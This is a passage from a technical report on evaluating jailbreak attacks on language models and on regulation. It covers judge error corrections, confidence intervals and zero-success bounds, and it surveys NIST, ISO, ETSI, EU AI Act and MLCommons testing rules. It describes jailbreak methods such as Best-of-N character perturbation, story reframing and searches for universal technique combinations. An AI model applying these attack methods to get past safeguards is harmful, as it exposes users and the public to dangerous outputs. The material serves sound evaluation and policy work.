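Suppose a share $h$ of the answers is really harmful. The judge misses a share $f_-$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f_+$ of the harmless ones. On average, the measured rate is

$$m = (1-f_-)\,h + f_+\,(1-h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{m-f_+}{1-f_--f_+}.$$

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their automated judge against human labels for 600 answers. The judge missed 23.6% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. With those error rates, a measured rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of

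$$\frac{0.40-0.023}{1-0.236-0.023} \approx 51\%.$$

A measured rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 3.6%, so the same judge can understate high rates and overstate low ones.

The research organisation FAR.AI, which publishes the leaderboard, counts a jailbreak as universal if the judge finds that it works on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as biology or cyberattacks. With the error rates above, a jailbreak would have to work on 98% of requests to score 75% on average. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but expect the comparison between models to hold because the error rates were similar across models.

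The error rates varied more between subjects. The judge missed 33% of harmful answers about biology and 11.4% of those about cyberattacks, so an uncorrected comparison would make biology look safer than it is. The overall error rates may also differ in normal use. The researchers chose 400 of the 600 answers so that the judge had called half of them successes and half failures. If most attempts fail in normal use, the judge will miss a larger share of harmful answers than it did in this sample.

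A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still rank them wrongly. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge misses 24% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones for the first model, but misses 10% and wrongly flags 30% for the second.

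The choice of judge has also reversed the ranking of real models. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Take a model that never gives a harmful answer and a judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the evaluator will record at least one success in 80 attempts for

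$$1-0.977^{80} \approx 84\%$$

of goals. The correction above works for individual answers, so an evaluator can't simply apply it to a rate that counts success on any attempt.

### Why precision is not enough

Some researchers correct for a judge's errors using its precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms, but to account for harmful answers the judge missed, the evaluator also has to divide by the judge's recall, the share of harmful answers it catches.

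Gao tested four judges on 596 answers with human labels. One was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained specifically to recognise successful jailbreaks. The others were small general-purpose chat models with instructions to act as judges. Gao's counts imply that people considered about 45% of the answers harmful, and they also give the rate each judge would have reported:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate | Rate × precision |
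|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

Dividing the last column by recall gives about 45% for every judge, as it must when precision and recall come from the same answers. Gao acknowledges that multiplying by precision doesn't fix low recall. Gao didn't tune the chat models' instructions, so better wording might have helped them.

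A judge's precision can differ greatly from one set of answers to another. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers in Gao's set. If only 5% of the answers in a new test were harmful, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 20% of all answers, and only a quarter of those flags would be correct. Multiplying 20% by the old precision gives 17%, more than three times the true rate. The formula with $f_-$ and $f_+$ gives 5% if the error rates stay the same.

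### Which request the judge sees

Judges such as the HarmBench classifier read the model's answer and a description of the forbidden request. If an attack has rewritten the request, the evaluator can give the judge either version. Xu and colleagues define success using the original request, because the rewritten one may differ too much for the judge to recognise the attacker's intent.

Hong and colleagues tested how much this matters on the saved answers from their comparison of four helper models for ABJAttack. They gave the classifier the same answers twice, first with the full attack prompt and then with the original request. Their main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, saw only the answers:

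| Helper model | Classifier with attack prompt | Classifier with original request | Main judge, answer only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Vicuna | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |

Showing the classifier the original request instead of the attack prompt changed the measured success rate by 71 to 87 percentage points. It also moved Vicuna from third-best helper to best.

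Hong and colleagues suggest that an attack's wording may influence the decision of a judge that reads the attack prompt. A judge that reads the original request instead may miss a harmful answer that takes an indirect form. For 25–46% of the answers, the main judge flagged harm and the classifier, which was shown the original request, did not. Nobody had labelled these answers by hand, so the experiment shows how much the judges disagree but not which is right.

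### Judges on difficult answers

In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that the same classifier was right only 45% of the time on answers from Llama 3.1 8B to plain requests, in a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The four judges in the study averaged little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

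The two results are compatible because they come from very different sets of answers. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels, but only for answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals that almost any judge gets right. People considered 1,437 of the remaining answers harmful, or 22% (the paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). The study therefore shows that judges are unreliable on difficult answers, but doesn't measure their accuracy on everything a model writes.

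Difficult answers still matter a lot when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one attack in the study, changes random characters in a request and retries up to 10,000 times per goal. On a small Gemma model, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

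Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some goals they agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Keeping only the 41 goals out of 100 that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but it restricted the test to harms that automated judges already recognise.

People also disagree about whether an attack succeeded, partly because they define success differently. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Timm and colleagues required specific, usable detail. An answer with useless instructions could therefore count as a successful attack in the first study but not in the second.

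### Margins of error

A success rate measured on a limited number of prompts needs a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest method, which takes the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors, works poorly near zero. For two successes in 100, it gives about −1% to 5%, although a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues use, gives 0.6% to 7.0%.

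Correcting for the judge's errors makes the interval wider. With 100 answers and a measured rate of 40%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. The correction in the earlier example raises the estimate to 51%. It also raises the standard error to 6.6 points, because the formula divides by 0.741. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates would widen the interval further.

When the evaluator tests a model with and without a defence on the same $n$ requests, the margin of error for the gain depends on how many answers change. If the defence turns $b$ answers from harmful to safe and $c$ from safe to harmful, the standard error of the gain is about

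$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose a defence lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 30% on 100 requests. If it stops 12 attacks that had succeeded ($b = 12$) and lets through 2 that had failed ($c = 2$), the 95% interval for the gain is about 3 to 17 points, which is good evidence that the defence helps. If $b = 30$ and $c = 20$, the gain is still ten points, but the interval is about −4 to 24.

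These intervals account for chance variation between requests but not for errors in judging. The interval for RPO's average gain was −4.3 to −2.1 points with Hong and colleagues' main judge, and 0.7 to 3.5 points with a judge that only checks for refusal phrases. Both intervals exclude zero, but their signs are opposite, so whether RPO appears to help or harm depends on the judge.

### What zero successes rules out

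If an attack has a chance $p$ of success on each of $n$ independent trials, it fails every time with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no successes:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 100 attempts all fail, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the limit is about 0.3%.

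The trials have to be independent samples of whatever the claim is about. An evaluator who fails 100 times on each of ten goals has 1,000 failures but has learned about only ten goals. If 5% of all goals were vulnerable, a random sample of ten would contain no vulnerable goals 60% of the time.

In mid-2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each of several models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the last two, this puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of combinations chosen this way that are universal jailbreaks. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000.

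An attacker can also choose combinations deliberately. When an experienced tester selected 500 combinations, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Neither set contained any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The $3/n$ limit applies to a fixed attack, or to a fixed way of choosing attacks. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise during the test, and early failures don't limit the chance of success later. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers because running them on every combination would have taken too many resources. They therefore treat a result of zero as a lower bound on the resources needed to find a universal jailbreak with their method, and say that it doesn't guarantee security.

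## What standards bodies and regulators require

A regulator who wants evidence that a model is secure must specify the attacker, the attacks, the attack budget and who or what judges success, just as a researcher must. The regulator must also decide what result counts as a pass. None of the main official documents in force in late 2026 does all of this. Together they define terms, list threats, give general guidance and require testing, but they mostly leave the developer to choose the attacks and the acceptable result.

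### Vocabularies, guidance and duties to test

In the United States, the main document is NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, whose current edition dates from March 2025. Vassilev has said that other documents can use its new index to refer precisely to individual attacks and defences, and that companies can use it to build products that check compliance. But the taxonomy itself sets no requirements. Vassilev and colleagues intend it to give later standards and practice guides a common language.

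NIST's guidance on testing is also general. Its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations evaluate and document a system's security and resilience. NIST also distributes Dioptra, free software for measuring how attacks affect a model, but the evaluator has to choose the attacks and decide what result is good enough.

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Genorma's catalogue, *standards on artificial intelligence*, describes the first part as background on evaluation methods. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. An evaluator could use it to plan a proof that a network withstands small changes to an image, but would have to specify the permitted changes and the required result.

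ISO and IEC are also preparing ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats to AI, which was still a draft in May 2026. Their ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing AI systems and has a planned part on red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, recorded the series as under development in July.

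ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and computing, requires tests in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (EN 304 223), which became a European standard in December 2025. To comply, developers must test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and organisations must test a system before deploying it. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, independent testers and retesting after each major update.

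The ETSI standard doesn't specify which attacks to run or for how long, so a developer could satisfy the testing provisions with a weak attack. It does require developers to reassess the threats whenever they introduce a new setting or configuration, which would often include a new defence. This could lead a developer to ask whether a defence against evasion has made membership inference easier. The standard doesn't require a measurement, so the developer could answer by argument alone.

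Two companion documents may help. TS 104 216 covers how to assess compliance with the standard, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. TR 103 910 gives methods and metrics for testing correctness, robustness, bias and security, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. As a technical report, it imposes no requirements, so developers can choose the methods that suit them.

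### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes resistance to attack a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or an AI safety component in a medical device. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (usually the developer) must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

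- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which corrupts a pre-trained component that the developer builds on
- adversarial examples, or evasion
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no test procedure or maximum attack success rate. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but the thresholds only have to suit the system's purpose. Two companies selling similar hiring software could therefore choose different attacks and thresholds. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

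The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. This year's amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations responsible, missed the Commission's deadlines of April 2025 and then August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management.

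Separate rules for large language models already apply. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools, and must carry out and document adversarial testing. But European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not even requested standards for these models by October 2026. The Commission instead points providers to a code of practice, which lacks the legal benefit of a standard.

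### The draft standard for Article 15

CEN and CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026), known as prEN 18282, would supply the technical detail for paragraph 5. National standards bodies began reviewing it in May 2026, and CEN and CENELEC planned to publish the final version in January 2027.

The draft has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and exploitation of the model. It also covers when to test during a system's life, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, "composite and red-team testing", and acceptance criteria. This is closer to a complete method than anything else on the official list. However, the testing chapter is less than four pages long, and the clauses on composite testing and acceptance criteria together fill less than one. That is too short to give numerical limits on every attack for systems as different as a medical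 scanner and a hiring program, so providers will probably have to set their own limits.

The draft's definitions could also lead to gaps in testing, because a provider who tested only small perturbations would miss other attacks that the draft covers. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". A jailbreak that retells a harmful request as a story doesn't fit this definition, but it does fit the draft's broader definition of model evasion, which covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection.

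CEN and CENELEC accept that nobody can eliminate every risk and say the draft doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible when the techniques are immature, but it makes providers' results harder to compare.

This table shows what each document contains:

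| Document | Status | Attacks it names | Testing | Combined defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Published March 2025 | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks, model extraction, jailbreaks, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks | No procedure or pass mark | No test |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Published | None in particular; deals with robustness to changed inputs | Methods to choose from, no pass mark | No test |
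| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in May 2026 | Threats specific to AI, including data poisoning | Guidance, no pass mark | No test |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025 | Data poisoning, model inversion, membership inference, indirect prompt injection | Duty to test, no procedure or pass mark | No test |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 | Data and model poisoning, evasion, model inversion, membership inference, model extraction, prompt injection | Types of test and a short clause on acceptance criteria | Possibly under composite testing |

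(Model inversion means working out sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs.)

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI Act standards could skip the final formal vote if the earlier review goes well. The committee would then deal with reviewers' comments in the next version, so any weakness in the draft's testing clauses could remain in the first edition.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will check whether each published standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission will list the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider who follows it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. If the standard lets providers choose their own attacks, some could gain that presumption by testing against weak ones.

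### Audit duties in the United States

American law has focused on who must check a system and how often. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) to have an independent audit every year. Since January 2026, California has required such developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor.

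Rules can require an audit without specifying how to test security. If an auditor checks only whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, two developers could both pass after running very different attacks, and nobody could tell from the audits which model was harder to attack.

New York City prescribes a calculation for measuring discrimination, though not security. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law that requires an independent bias audit before employers use certain automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

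The law specifies the metric but sets no minimum ratio for passing. Even specifying a metric would be harder for security, because the auditor can calculate selection rates from records of what the tool did, but an attack success rate also depends on which attacks the auditor tried.

### MLCommons' common measure for jailbreaks

Industry has come closer than governments to a shared test for chatbots. In October 2025, MLCommons, a consortium best known for benchmarks of computing speed, released version 0.5 of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark as a trial.

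The evaluator first gives a model hazardous requests in plain form and measures the share of safe answers. The evaluator then applies jailbreak techniques to the requests and measures again. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap:

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe answers to plain requests} - \text{safe answers under attack}.$$

The share of safe answers fell by an average of about 20 percentage points among 39 models that work with text, and about 25 points among five that also accept images.

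Including plain requests is good practice because it separates the effect of the jailbreaks from harmful answers the model would have given anyway. But the drop in safe answers from plain to jailbroken requests is, on its own, a poor guide to which model is safer. If model A's safe answers fall from 95% to 75% and model B's fall from 60% to 50%, B's drop is half as large, but B gives twice as many harmful answers under attack.

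The gap can be negative. Ministral-8B, which became less harmful under attack in the PromptSecurity experiment, would have a resilience gap of 44.8 − 75.2 = −30.4 points. That looks better than perfect resilience, although the model gave harmful answers to most plain requests. Anyone comparing models by this gap therefore needs to see both figures behind it.

The benchmark's standard result is one comparison per system, with whatever defences the system already has, so the gap also doesn't measure how much a defence helps. The benchmark covers only one class of attack.

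### Should regulators fix the test?

The first argument for a fixed test is fairness. A company needs to know what its product must withstand before selling it, and a regulator who orders a product off the market has to show which requirement it failed. Two laboratories testing the same product should reach the same verdict. If each laboratory invents its own attacks, the verdict depends on the laboratory's skill, which gives companies a reason to hire the least skilled one.

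AutoAttack, which runs attacks on image classifiers with fixed settings, exposed weaknesses in many defences that had looked sound in their developers' own tests. A regulator with a similar test could therefore quickly reject many weak products.

A product's clean record against a fixed list of attack prompts can be almost meaningless as evidence of security, as it was for GPT-5 Mini in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Once a list becomes a legal requirement, developers also have a strong incentive to train against it. Keeping prompts secret, as MLCommons did with half of the 24,000 in its original safety benchmark, helps by preventing developers from training on those exact prompts. However, developers can still build a defence that recognises known techniques and fails against new ones.

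Volkswagen exploited a predictable laboratory emissions test by programming diesel cars to recognise it and pollute less while it was running. The EU kept a laboratory test and the same legal limit on emissions, but added a test on public roads, where conditions are harder to predict because the route, traffic and weather vary within set limits.

AI systems also change after the test. ETSI (2026) published a specification for automated, continuous assessment, arguing that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for systems that developers keep updating and retraining. Continuous assessment would catch an update that weakens a defence against a known attack. It wouldn't find a new kind of attack unless someone also kept updating the attacks used in the assessment.

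A rule that sets a list of attacks and a pass mark would also have to specify the number of attack attempts and limit retakes, or a persistent company could pass by luck. Suppose no more than five of 100 attacks may succeed. A system with a true attack success rate of 7% would still pass 29% of the time if the attempts are independent. If the company may retake the test twice with new attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to 64%.

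Fixed tests are most open to criticism when a regulator treats a pass as proof of security. A regulator learns much more from a failure than from a pass, because one working attack is enough to show a weakness. A fixed test is therefore a good minimum requirement, and independent experts can then attack the products that pass it.

For that second stage, a regulator can set the attacker's access, budget and goals, as well as the judge and the pass mark, while leaving the choice of attacks open. Results would still vary with the experts' skill, and a system tested in 2028 might face stronger attacks than one tested in 2027. That makes comparisons between years less exact, but a regulator deciding whether a product is safe to sell needs to know how it withstands current attacks.
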